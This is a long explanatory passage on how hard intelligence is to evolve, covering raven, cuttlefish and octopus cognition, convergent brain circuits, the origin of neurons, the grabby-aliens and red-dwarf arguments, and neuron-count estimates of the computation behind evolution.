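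In a 2016 study of 28 bird species, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that the part of a raven's brain that corresponds to the cortex has as many neurons as a capuchin monkey's cortex, although the raven's whole brain weighs about 14 grams and the capuchin's about 52. Total neuron counts can be a misleading measure of intelligence, however. Elephants have three times as many neurons as we do, but about 98% are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Most of an octopus's neurons control its arms.

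### What the animals can do

Most early reports of clever birds were anecdotes. *Why are ravens smart?* reports that the biologist Bernd Heinrich found more than 1,000 descriptions of ravens as smart, all but one of them anecdotal. Over the last three decades, researchers have replaced such anecdotes with controlled experiments.

Some of the best-known experiments involve tools. In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, although nobody had trained her to. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box of food with a stone tool. The researchers then took the box away, offered the ravens a choice between the tool and several useless objects, and brought the box back later. The ravens usually chose the tool and kept it until the box returned, even when that took 17 hours.

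This test followed an earlier one with apes. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call let five bonobos and five orangutans choose among suitable and unsuitable tools for an apparatus they couldn't reach yet. The apes often picked a suitable tool, carried it to another room and brought it back an hour later. In another version, they saved tools overnight, for 14 hours.

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that eight hand-raised ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on a set of tests designed for primates. The tests covered skills such as tracking hidden objects, judging quantities and following a person's gaze. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* cites more than 20 ways in which captive elephants used tools without having learned them from others, such as reaching for food with a stick held in the trunk.

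Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, are much more distantly related to us. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021) put two kinds of food behind transparent doors. One door opened at once to a piece of prawn, and the other opened after a delay to live shrimp, which the cuttlefish preferred. A cuttlefish that took the prawn lost the shrimp. The longest delays that the six animals tolerated ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, but when the shrimp's door never opened, they took the prawn. Those that waited longer also learned faster when the researchers swapped which of two signals led to a reward.

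Cuttlefish also remember what they ate, where and when. In *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, one kind of prey returned to one location after an hour, and a better kind returned to another location only after three hours. The cuttlefish learned to go to the right place depending on how long ago they had last eaten. They do this without a hippocampus, which mammals rely on for such memories.

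The best-known evidence about octopuses is a 2009 report by Julian Finn and colleagues that wild veined octopuses collected halves of coconut shells, carried them off and later assembled them into a shelter. According to ScienceBlog's *Tool use in an invertebrate*, the team saw octopuses carry stacked shells for up to 20 metres on four occasions. Whether this counts as tool use depends on the definition, since hermit crabs also carry shells for protection. Finn's team thought it did, because the shells were no use to the octopus while it carried them. In the laboratory, three of the nine octopuses in *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses* learned to unscrew a cap to reach a shrimp.

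These small samples matter less here than they would in most research, because if even one octopus can solve a problem, its lineage has evolved the ability to solve it. They matter more when researchers compare averages between species or look for correlations, such as the one between waiting and learning in six cuttlefish.

### Whether the tests measure the same ability

Similar performance can come from different kinds of thinking. In 2016, Christian Rutz and colleagues gave pliable plant stems to 18 wild-caught New Caledonian crows, and ten bent their tools much as Betty had bent her wire into a hook. This suggests that bending is part of the species' normal behaviour, so Betty's hook may not have come from a flash of insight.

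Something similar may be true of planning. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated an animal that learns only by associating actions with rewards, and it reproduced the main results of planning experiments with ravens and apes. A tool had become valuable to the simulated animal by leading to food in training, so the animal would pick it up again without imagining the future. The ravens and apes may still have been planning, but these experiments can't establish that they were.

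*Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* describes a related doubt about corvids, the crow family. Many studies tested each species on something it specialises in, such as tool use in New Caledonian crows and hiding food in scrub jays, so the birds might have a set of narrow skills instead of general intelligence. There is also no equivalent of an IQ test that works across species. The ravens' scores on the primate tests are some evidence against this doubt, because ravens don't normally use tools and the tests covered many skills. But the researchers who gave those tests warned that ravens and apes may have reached similar scores through different mental processes.

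Self-control seems easier to compare across species, but the results depend on the test. *The comparative science of "self-control"* discusses a study of 567 animals from 36 species. In one of the study's two tasks, an animal had to reach around the side of a transparent cylinder to get food instead of reaching straight for it. Species with larger brains did better. The review argues that the study captured only one form of self-control. In 2016, Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens did as well on the cylinder task as chimpanzees, whose brains are more than 20 times larger.

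There is also evidence that these tests measure something general rather than a collection of unrelated skills. Chimpanzees with more self-control did better across a set of 13 cognitive tests. *Waiting for a better possibility* found a similar pattern in Eurasian jays. One jay ignored a piece of cheese for five and a half minutes to get a mealworm, and the jays that could wait longest also tended to do better on other tasks.

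The doubts about planning also apply to apes. If ravens and apes both pass a test by associative learning, the test shows that similar learning abilities evolved or persisted in both lineages, but not whether planning did. We should count the second origin as one of flexible learning and problem solving, not of reasoning like ours.

### Separate brain circuits in birds and mammals

Birds don't have a neocortex. For the first half of the twentieth century, anatomists took this to mean that bird behaviour was mostly reflexive. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that a region of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) had circuits much like those in the mammalian neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from their common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the DVR and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo's pallium, a brain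 region that all vertebrates have, and concluded that the two structures had evolved separately.

The dispute affects how the convergence rule applies. If birds and mammals inherited their circuits from a common ancestor, the circuits evolved only once, before 320 million years ago, and that step could have been arbitrarily improbable. If the circuits evolved separately, they evolved twice from a simpler starting point.

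*Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) describes new evidence published in *Science* in February 2025. Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues followed cells in the embryos of chickens, mice and geckos, using a technique that identifies a cell's type from its active genes. The adult circuits were very similar, as Karten had found, but the neurons formed at different times, in different orders and in different regions, as Puelles had found. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues made a detailed atlas of the cells in a bird's pallium and found that birds build similar circuits out of different kinds of neurons.

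García-Moreno's collaborators concluded that the circuits are convergent. According to Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), birds and mammals did not inherit them from a common ancestor. Other research still points to a large shared inheritance. A third study in *Science* found that mice, chickens and humans share some of the DNA that controls how these regions develop. The neurons that silence other neurons are also similar in birds and mammals. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* concludes that the common ancestor probably already had all the main divisions of the pallium. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces the basic connections and layout of the neocortex back to the earliest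 vertebrates.

The new evidence therefore favours the view that birds and mammals evolved the finished circuits separately from shared materials. It reveals less about intelligence than the headlines suggested, because the researchers studied sensory circuits in chickens and mice, neither of which is considered especially intelligent. The traits that distinguish crows from chickens and apes from mice evolved later, within birds and mammals respectively. Crows and apes would therefore have expanded and refined their circuits separately even if all birds and mammals had inherited the same ones.

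Von Economo neurons, a type of large neuron linked to complex social behaviour, also evolved separately in primates, whales, elephants and raccoons, according to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*.

### Whether other brains could be scaled up

Suppose we accept that octopuses, crows and apes evolved complex cognition separately. Shulman distinguishes three explanations that still fit:

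- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once animals have simple nervous systems.
- Animals reach the level of crows, octopuses and chimpanzees easily, but the step from there to humans is hard.
- The common ancestor had a brain plan that was unusually easy to extend. We find it in our past because planets with less promising plans rarely produce observers.

Shulman and Bostrom also warn that a brain can do well on some problems with a design that can't be extended to others. They compare this to chess programs, which outplay humans but can't easily be adapted to anything else. If an octopus's brain is like that, how easily it evolved is weak evidence of how hard it is to evolve a mind like ours.

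In rodents, neurons get larger as brains do, so a rodent-style brain with our 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. In primates, the density of neurons hardly changes with brain size, and our brains have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of their weight. Herculano-Houzel therefore described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. This suggests that our ancestors needed no new kind of brain after the first primates, though they may have needed changes in how the neurons connect.

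Crows and parrots pack neurons even more tightly than primates do, but flight may limit their intelligence because a flying animal can't carry a heavy head. Most octopus species live only a year or two, and the mother dies at about the time her eggs hatch, so each octopus has to learn everything for itself. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* treats the learning and memory of these mostly solitary animals as evidence that complex cognition doesn't require social life. But without long lives or teaching, an octopus would gain little from a brain that could support more learning.

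Obstacles of this kind could explain why octopuses and crows did not become more intelligent even if their brains could have evolved further, but they are not evidence that this was possible. Chimpanzees are the best evidence about this stage because our ancestors started from a brain much like theirs, but that also means they are not an independent case.

### What the common ancestors supplied

Eyes illustrate how much a common ancestor can contribute. They evolved in many lineages, and the eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies are built very differently. But they all detect light with proteins called opsins, and they all depend on related versions of a gene called PAX6. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory activated the mouse version of this gene in the legs and wings of fruit flies, and extra fly eyes grew there. The gene therefore triggers the growth of whatever eye the animal can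 build. The last common ancestor of all these animals already had opsins and PAX6. If either took extraordinary luck to evolve, we could not tell from the many times eyes evolved later.

*Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver 2007) makes this a general objection to evidence from convergence. Animals that evolved eyes independently shared their first 3,500 million years of history and have been separate for only about the last 500 million, an eighth of the total. Lineweaver compares their shared genes to a limited set of toggle switches. Lineages that inherit the same switches will sometimes set them the same way, but aliens would not have those switches.

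The convergence rule tests only what evolved after the common ancestor, but Lineweaver's comparison adds the possibility that later convergence was easy only because of something rare in the shared past. The fraction of their history that two lineages share doesn't tell us how likely that is, because an animal could inherit an eighth of what it needed for complex cognition, or nearly all of it, from the same 3,500 million years.

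Learning itself is a plausible candidate for such an enabling trait in cognition. Eric Kandel's research on sea slugs showed that animals store memories by strengthening connections between neurons, and the proteins that make the changes last are much the same in slugs and mice. Every animal in the table could therefore have inherited the same basic learning rule, which would make the rule very old but not necessarily unlikely to evolve. In 2023 Jan Bielecki and colleagues found that box jellyfish, which have no central brain, can learn from collisions to avoid obstacles. If jellyfish learn by the same mechanism, it probably predates the worm-like ancestor. Any lucky step would then have been in the origin of neurons, for which there is no clear second case to compare.

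### Luck that every lineage shared

If the laws of physics, the Solar System or Earth's geology are unusually favourable to intelligence, crows have benefited as much as we have, so counting clever species on Earth can't reveal this kind of luck.

The asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago may be another example. Harry Jerison popularised the encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain weight with what is typical for a mammal of its size. In one reading of the older fossil data, EQ hardly rose during the age of dinosaurs and began to climb immediately after the impact. Large-brained mammals and birds would then not be independent successes, because they would all owe their brains to the same impact.

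Later research doesn't fit this well. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues scanned the skulls of early mammals and reported in 2022 that relative brain size fell after the impact because bodies grew faster than brains. Brains caught up only about 10 million years later. Some small feathered dinosaurs had also evolved relatively large brains long before the impact. Octopuses and cuttlefish both have large brains, and their lineages separated more than 200 million years ago, so either their common ancestor already had a large brain or large brains evolved twice among cephalopods.

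Even if the impact was necessary, it was probably not extraordinarily lucky. Asteroids of that size hit the Earth every few hundred million years, so most planets that stay habitable for billions of years should be hit several times. Perhaps only an impact of the right strength would have worked, since a weaker one might have left the dinosaurs in place and a stronger one might have killed the mammals. In that case the impact could have been quite lucky, but the odds would still be far better than one in 10^1000.

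### The origin of neurons

In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom wrote that nervous systems had evolved only once. If so, the convergence rule can't be used to test how hard this step was, and neurons could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. They also thought neurons might pose hidden difficulties for AI designers, because computer models that predict neurons' behaviour well may still miss something important.

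Research on comb jellies, or ctenophores, which are sea animals that look somewhat like jellyfish, has since cast doubt on the single origin of neurons. In 2014 Leonid Moroz and colleagues published the genome of one comb jelly, the Pacific sea gooseberry. The species lacked many of the genes that other animals use to build neurons, and its neurons didn't seem to use several common chemical messengers, including serotonin and dopamine. Moroz concluded that comb jellies had evolved neurons separately. In 2023 Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues found that part of a young comb jelly's nervous system is a continuous network, in which the neurons are fused together instead of passing signals across gaps.

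Whether neurons evolved once or twice depends partly on which group of animals branched off first. Sponges have no neurons, so if they branched off first, neurons could have evolved once, after the split. If comb jellies branched off first, neurons either evolved twice or evolved once and then disappeared from sponges. Such a loss is possible, because animals have often lost complex organs that they no longer needed. In 2023 Darrin Schultz and colleagues compared the arrangement of genes on chromosomes and concluded that comb jellies branched off first. In 2025 Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King combined several kinds of genetic data and found more support for sponges branching off first.

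A clear second origin of neurons would matter a great deal, because comb jellies are not our ancestors and our existence didn't require them to have neurons. By the same calculation as before, a second origin would make it very unlikely that neurons evolve only extremely rarely, at least among early animals. Those animals had some advantages, since choanoflagellates, the closest single-celled relatives of animals, already have several of the proteins that neurons use to send signals. Luck could therefore still have played a part before the first animals. At present, one origin and two both fit the evidence reasonably well, so comb jellies shift the odds only a little.

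Shulman and Bostrom also consider an evolutionary dead end that would not show up in the number of origins or their dates. Nervous systems might evolve easily but rarely have a design that can grow into a large brain, and a planet could get stuck if animals with a poor design fill the niches first. Comb jellies have never evolved anything like a brain, but neither have jellyfish, whose neurons probably share an origin with ours. The simplicity of these animals may therefore be due more to how they live than to the neurons they started with.

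### The step to human intelligence

No other species on Earth has language, science or machines like ours. Lineweaver argued in a 2007 paper that such intelligence is peculiar to our species, a view he later defended against Hanson. The paper defined this intelligence as the ability to build radio telescopes, so that astronomers could in principle check for it on other planets.

The astronomers Frank Drake and Carl Sagan had taken the rise in EQ among our ancestors as a sign of a general trend. Lineweaver replied that we chose to measure relative brain size because ours is the largest. An elephant could measure noses instead and would find that its ancestors' noses had grown steadily for millions of years. Any extreme feature will show such a trend when we look back from the species that has it. In most lineages that split from ours, EQ stayed about the same.

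This is a good reply to Drake and Sagan, but the convergence rule doesn't require a trend. If only one lineage in a thousand evolved a complex brain, a planet with tens of thousands of lineages would still produce plenty of complex brains. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr had made a point similar to Lineweaver's, that of more than 28 animal phyla, only the chordates had evolved intelligence, with cephalopods a doubtful second. This shows that the chance for each lineage is low, but how hard intelligence is to evolve depends on the chance for a whole planet.

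Lineweaver also noted that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a telescope, and that octopuses haven't built one in 600 million years of separate evolution. This is reasonable evidence that a large brain is not enough for a species to build one, particularly if it lives under water and has no hands. But the test is demanding, since *Homo sapiens* also failed it for about 300,000 years. The people who built the first radio telescopes in the 1930s had much the same brains as people who had only stone tools.

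Much of the difference between human and ape cognition seems to lie in how people learn from each other. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a set of cognitive tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tests about objects, space and quantities, but the children did much better at learning from others and understanding what others wanted. Small improvements in teaching and copying might have allowed knowledge to build up over generations. Mills and colleagues quote a comparative study that found no higher cognitive ability in humans that lacks precursors in other animals. But the existence of precursors doesn't make the human combination of abilities likely to evolve, and human language is far beyond anything in other species.

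Humans may have prevented a second species from evolving human-level intelligence by driving similar species to extinction, but there may also have been too little time for one to evolve. If human-level intelligence evolved somewhere on Earth once every 50 million years on average, the chance of a second species reaching it within 300,000 years of the first would be only about 0.6%. Almost every civilisation would then be alone on its planet, even if it hadn't harmed its rivals. The absence of other technological species today is therefore almost no evidence that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve.

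Other human species were the closest thing to a second case of human-level intelligence. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, controlled fire, made glue from birch bark and buried some of their dead. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, perhaps because of us. But our lineage separated from theirs only 500,000 to 800,000 years ago, from an ancestor that already had a large brain and made stone tools, and the two groups later interbred. Neanderthals are therefore at most evidence that the changes of the last few hundred thousand years were not hard to evolve. They provide no evidence about how hard it was for our ancestors' brains to triple in size over several million years.

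Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among primates, or even that we might not recognise the traces of an industrial civilisation from hundreds of millions of years ago. We cannot rule out either possibility, but nobody has found evidence for them.

Timing gives a better test. The hard-steps model allows the last hard step to have happened recently. But if that step could start from any animal with ape-like or dolphin-like abilities, it should usually have taken hundreds of millions of years. Dolphins had evolved large brains by about 20 million years ago, and the common ancestor of the great apes lived roughly 15 million years ago. If the step could have started 20 million years ago and Earth stays habitable for another 1 billion years, human-level intelligence evolved within the first 2% of the time available. That timing is about 19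 times as probable with an average wait of 20 million years as with one far longer than the time available.

The factor depends on when a suitable starting point for the last step first existed. If cephalopods that lived 200 million years ago could have served as one, the factor falls to about 2. It would also be smaller if large-brained lineages tend to die out early, as in Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's model of fragile complex life. And if the last step required an animal with hands, a social life and a brain like a chimpanzee's, the wait may have been short because the rare event was the evolution of that combination.

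## Evidence from other stars and the absence of visible aliens

Studying clever animals can't reveal luck that every lineage on Earth shared, but studying other stars could in principle. Astronomers have found no sign of technology around any other star, and Hanson argued in 1998 that this absence limits how easy the whole path from dead matter to a spacefaring civilisation can be.

Life on Earth has spread into almost every place it could reach. If even a few members of a civilisation settled other stars and their descendants kept spreading, they would fill a galaxy in a small fraction of its age. Hanson expected settlers to change what they settled in ways we could notice, for instance by surrounding stars with solar collectors. Yet none of the roughly 10^21 stars in our past seems to have started such an expansion. At least one step leading to it must therefore be very improbable, and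 Hanson called the total improbability of the steps the Great Filter.

The filter limits a product of two chances:

chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours × chance that such a civilisation expands visibly < about 1 in 10^21

Most of the filter is behind us if planets very rarely produce civilisations like ours. Most of it is ahead if such civilisations nearly always die out, stay at home or remain hidden. Hanson concluded that finding independently evolved life elsewhere would be bad news for us, because the easier the early steps are, the more of the filter must lie ahead.

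### Why some of the silence was guaranteed

An expanding civilisation that had reached Earth long ago would probably have prevented us from evolving. Observers like us therefore appear only where nobody arrived first, so Earth being unsettled is no more informative than intelligence having evolved here. Useful evidence comes from places that we can see but from which settlers could not yet have reached us.

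The region where a civilisation could be visible to us without having reached us shrinks as its expansion speed rises. If civilisations expand at a fraction v of the speed of light, and we ignore the expansion of the universe, then those that began in a fraction v³ of the places and times we can observe would already be here. At half the speed of light, this is 12.5%, so we could still see civilisations that began in the other 87.5%. At 99%, we could see only those that began in the remaining 3%. An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against slow expanders but weak evidence against very fast ones.

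The date at which humans evolved is evidence that even fast-expanding civilizations are uncommon. If they were common, they would have filled the universe long ago, and any observers who evolved on a planet they had not reached would have done so much earlier than we did.

### Why humans look early

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) combines this reasoning with the hard-steps model. With four hard steps, the chance of producing advanced life grows as the fourth power of the time available, so a planet that stays habitable 100 times as long as Earth is 100 million times as likely to produce it. The ratio is smaller if the steps stop being hard over such a long time. For example, if each step takes on average ten times Earth's habitable window, the long-lived planet will almost certainly produce advanced life, and is about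 250,000 times as likely to do so as Earth.

About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times longer. If their planets stay habitable, most advanced life should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues found that if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we would be among the earliest 1% in nearly every version of their model. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, we would be in about the earliest tenth if advanced life requires six hard steps.

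They explained our seemingly early date with a deadline. Civilisations they call "grabby" expand, visibly change the regions they control and keep others from evolving there. If these civilisations will soon fill the universe, no untouched planets will remain for others to evolve on, so our date is not unusually early.

The model has three parameters:

| Parameter | How Hanson and colleagues estimated it | Estimate |
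|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation rises with time | Number of hard steps in Earth's history | A power of about 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| How often grabby civilisations appear | Assumption that our date is typical of the dates when they begin | About one per million galaxies |
| How fast they expand | We see no large altered regions in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

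The second estimate assumes only that a civilisation like ours could become grabby within about ten million years, not that humans will. From these values, Hanson and colleagues calculated that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

They also considered quiet civilisations, which don't expand. For even one to have ever existed in our galaxy, there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for each grabby one. For one to be active there now, the ratio would have to exceed 10 million, assuming each lasts a million years. A high ratio would make the search for aliens more promising but would also mean that few civilisations at our stage go on to expand.

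The model limits how hard intelligence can be to evolve, because the deadline can explain our earliness only if intelligence evolves often enough for some civilisation to impose it. Hanson and colleagues assume that an average galaxy has about 100 million stars, so one grabby civilisation per million galaxies is one per 10^14 stars. The chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours must be at least that high, since every grabby civilisation was once at our stage. This minimum is far below the 1 in 10 of Non-hard Intelligence but far above the 1 in 10^1000 of Hard Intelligence.

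### Objections to the deadline

The estimated power of 6 is uncertain. Hanson and colleagues based it on the roughly 1.1 billion years Earth has left, which suggests about four hard steps, and the roughly 0.4 billion years before life appeared, which suggests about twelve. The second estimate is relevant only if the origin of life was a hard step. A longer future for Earth's plants, or long delays while oxygen built up, would reduce the first estimate to two or three. But if planets could stay habitable for trillions of years, even one hard step would make us look early, so a lower power wouldn't remove the puzzle.

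Tristan Cook, who wrote Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, argued that our early date could instead be evidence of few hard steps. Overcoming Bias' *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* describes his example. Half of all planets stay habitable for 5 billion years and half for 100 billion, and observers find themselves on one of them after 4.5 billion years. With n hard steps, the probability density of that date is proportional to

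n × 4.5^(n − 1) / (5ⁿ + 100ⁿ)

This favours one hard step over two by about 11 to 1, and over three by about 160 to 1. Hanson replied on the same blog, agreeing that a small number of hard steps or short-lived planets would also explain why we appeared when we did. But he objected that Cook's priors had favoured both explanations from the start.

The earliness puzzle also depends on SSA. Under SIA, our own position is no less likely if many more observers live much later around other stars. Cook found that SIA nevertheless gives high confidence that grabby civilisations exist, because it favours hypotheses on which intelligence is common.

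In a video quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, the astronomer David Kipping made three criticisms of the grabby aliens model. It assumes hard steps, which may not exist. It ignores a simpler explanation, that small stars don't have habitable planets. And nobody could refute its claim that aliens expand at close to the speed of light. Hanson answered that he had inferred the speed from the empty sky, and that we will learn how fast spacecraft can travel long before we meet anyone. This doesn't fully answer the third criticism, because the inference assumes that grabby civilisations exist, and the sky would also look empty if there were none. The model would be easier to test if the regions these civilisations altered looked only slightly different from their surroundings. Hanson and colleagues calculated that the regions' borders should then appear as large circular arcs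 across the sky, which astronomers could look for.

### The red-dwarf puzzle

Kipping's simpler explanation concerns red dwarfs, or M dwarfs, the small, dim stars that make up about three-quarters of all stars. Kipping (2021), in *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox*, estimated that they are about 5 times as numerous as Sun-like stars and last about 20 times as long on average. If intelligence depends on a single very slow process, only about 1 observer in 100 should orbit a Sun-like star. If intelligence evolves quickly everywhere, red dwarfs' longer lives don't matter and about 1 observer in 6 should orbit a Sun-like star, but then the galaxy should be full of civilisations.

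An earlier analysis, *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star* (2017), treated the chance of intelligence evolving as proportional to a star's lifetime. Kipping pointed out that this can produce probabilities above 100%. If a planet of a Sun-like star has a 5% chance, a planet that lasts 100 times as long would have a 500% chance.

With several hard steps, the puzzle becomes much worse. The table assumes five times as many planets around red dwarfs as around Sun-like stars, and steps that remain hard throughout the longer window:

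| Hard steps | Red-dwarf planets habitable as long as Earth (5.5 billion years) | Habitable for 10 billion years | Habitable 20 times as long as Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 56 | 1 in 800,000 |

Each entry is the share of observers who would orbit a Sun-like star. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded from a similar calculation that something must make red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable for intelligent life than the Sun. This is one of the few predictions of the hard-steps model that doesn't depend on Earth's fossils, and they expected climate models and other evidence to confirm it eventually.

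Several things could make red dwarfs unsuitable for life. Many give off violent flares, and their planets orbit so close that one side may always face the star. Young red dwarfs are also much brighter than they later become, for up to a billion years or more, which could boil away a planet's oceans. Hanson and colleagues reply that planets covered by deep oceans would avoid most of these problems and seem to be common. A less drastic solution, suggested by the table, is that red-dwarf planets stay habitable for only about as long as Earth, which would remove most of the puzzle. This could happen because a planet's interior cools regardless of its star, and its climate may become uninhabitable once volcanoes and plate movements stop recycling carbon.

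Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, simulated a million stars over the history and future of the universe to compare how well these explanations predict both our early date and the Sun's mass. The hypothesis that stars below some minimum mass never have observers did about 1,600 times better than pure luck, 33 times better than a limited window alone, and about 70 times better than a universe-wide cut-off date such as the grabby deadline. A cut-off date doesn't explain why our star isn't small.

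But this wasn't a direct test of the grabby model, because Kipping left out the hard-steps power law and treated all stars above the minimum mass as equally likely hosts. He also acknowledged that someone could consider a universe with observers around every star more likely in advance because it contains more observers. Such a prior is close to SIA and could outweigh a factor of 1,600, but Kipping considered priors that strong dogmatic.

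### What telescopes have found

Telescope surveys suggest that rocky planets at the right distance for liquid water are common around red dwarfs, so a shortage of suitable orbits probably isn't the answer. The next question is whether those planets have air. The James Webb Space Telescope has studied TRAPPIST-1, a very small red dwarf about 40 light years away with seven rocky planets. An atmosphere carries heat from a planet's day side to its night side, so a bare planet has a hotter day side. Kipping's 2025 paper cites Webb results for the two innermost planets, b and c, that are consistent with bare rock. The results for planet e, which lies at a distance where water could be liquid, were still inconclusive in October 2025.

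These results only weakly support the prediction that red dwarfs are unsuitable. Planets b and c receive more light than Earth does, and larger red dwarfs may be less harmful to their planets than TRAPPIST-1 is. A handful of airless planets also can't establish a factor of 10,000. Evidence that red dwarfs are suitable would be more informative. If even 1% of red-dwarf planets were as suitable as Earth for 20 times as long, observers around red dwarfs would still outnumber those around Sun-like stars by about 8,000 to 1 with four hard steps. Air on planet e would not be enough to refute the prediction, since complex life may need much more than air, but signs of life on several red-dwarf planets would be strong evidence against it. Such signs would also bear on the view that there are no hard steps.

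### Hard evolution or a later barrier

The absence of visible aliens is evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve only to the extent that we would expect to see aliens if it were easy. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that interstellar expansion is impossible, invisible from Earth or avoided by every civilisation. If intelligence evolved easily, the chance of seeing no aliens by now would be about 20%, while if it were extremely hard to evolve, we would be certain to see none. Seeing none therefore favours the hypothesis that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve by a factor of about 5. If the 20% were 50%, the factor would be only 2. Searching more stars would not raise these factors, because a single reason, such as a physical limit on travel, could stop every civilisation at once.

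Hanson thinks such a universal barrier is unlikely, because engineers already have rough designs for interstellar craft and competition should favour whoever expands. If trillions of civilisations had reached our stage, he would find it strange that none had tried to expand. Kipping instead favours the view that intelligence may be nearly inevitable on a planet like ours but visible expansion almost never follows. SIA also favours a late barrier, as *sia doomsday the filter is ahead* argues, because an early one would leave fewer observers at our stage.

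Expansion might also be harder to see than Hanson assumed. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) notes that we can rule out that every Sun-like star has been settled, but not that every red dwarf has, and long-lived civilisations might prefer red dwarfs. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without the huge energy use that astronomers look for. It suggests searching for artefacts closer to Earth, for example in images of the Moon.

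Even if most of the filter is behind us, we can't tell from the absence of visible aliens which step was hard. The sky would look equally empty if life began around only one star in 10^21 and every later step were easy, or if life were everywhere and brains like ours almost never evolved. The evolution anchor would need a large correction only in the second case.

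## Published estimates of evolution's computation

Published estimates of the computation behind human evolution run from about 10^40 to 10^60 FLOP, and most include no correction for the possibility that Earth was lucky to evolve intelligence. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviewed many of these estimates and distinguished how much computation evolution performed on Earth from how much engineers would need to evolve intelligence on computers. Luck doesn't change the first amount, but the second could be far larger if Earth was lucky, because the engineers' search might fail.

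One early estimate counted organisms instead of computation. In 2004, the computer scientist Eric Baum suggested very roughly that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures had lived on Earth, as part of an argument that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force. As Shulman and Bostrom noted, he did not consider that the same search might have happened on many other planets.

### Counting neurons

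Shulman and Bostrom (2012) based their estimate on the number of neurons. In a genetic algorithm, testing each candidate usually takes the most computation. They thought a test for intelligence would probably have to simulate how a brain develops, learns and thinks, so the number of neurons matters more than the number of bodies. They left out evolution before nervous systems, since engineers with electrical power don't need to reinvent the chemistry that supplies cells with energy.

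That starting point is open to dispute. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in 2008 that people could repeat evolution's progress with less computation because nervous systems are so recent. Baum thought some developments relevant to AI came earlier, because the way genomes are organised already helps evolution search efficiently. If Baum was right, luck before the first neurons evolved could matter to engineers too.

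Shulman and Bostrom estimated the number of neurons by assuming 10^19 insects, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly. This is generous, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They multiplied the resulting 10^24 neurons by ten to account for all other animals, for a total of 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

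They then imagined a computer that simulates all these neurons over a billion years of evolution and finishes in one year. It would have to run a billion times faster than life, so

FLOPS needed = 10^25 neurons × FLOPS per neuron × 10^9

The computation needed per neuron depends on how detailed the simulation must be. The table gives the total FLOP for each option they listed, calculated by multiplying its FLOP per second by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

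| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that treat groups of neurons as a unit | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic neurons (the Hodgkin-Huxley model) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

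The published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end matches the inputs, but the lower end should be about 10^34, because 10^31 would mean that each neuron performs one operation every 17 minutes. Shulman and Bostrom's comment that even a century of continued progress would not close the gap between the computers of the time and this range also fits 10^34 better. The fastest supercomputer then managed 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. A century at that rate adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which would reach 10^31 but not 10^34.

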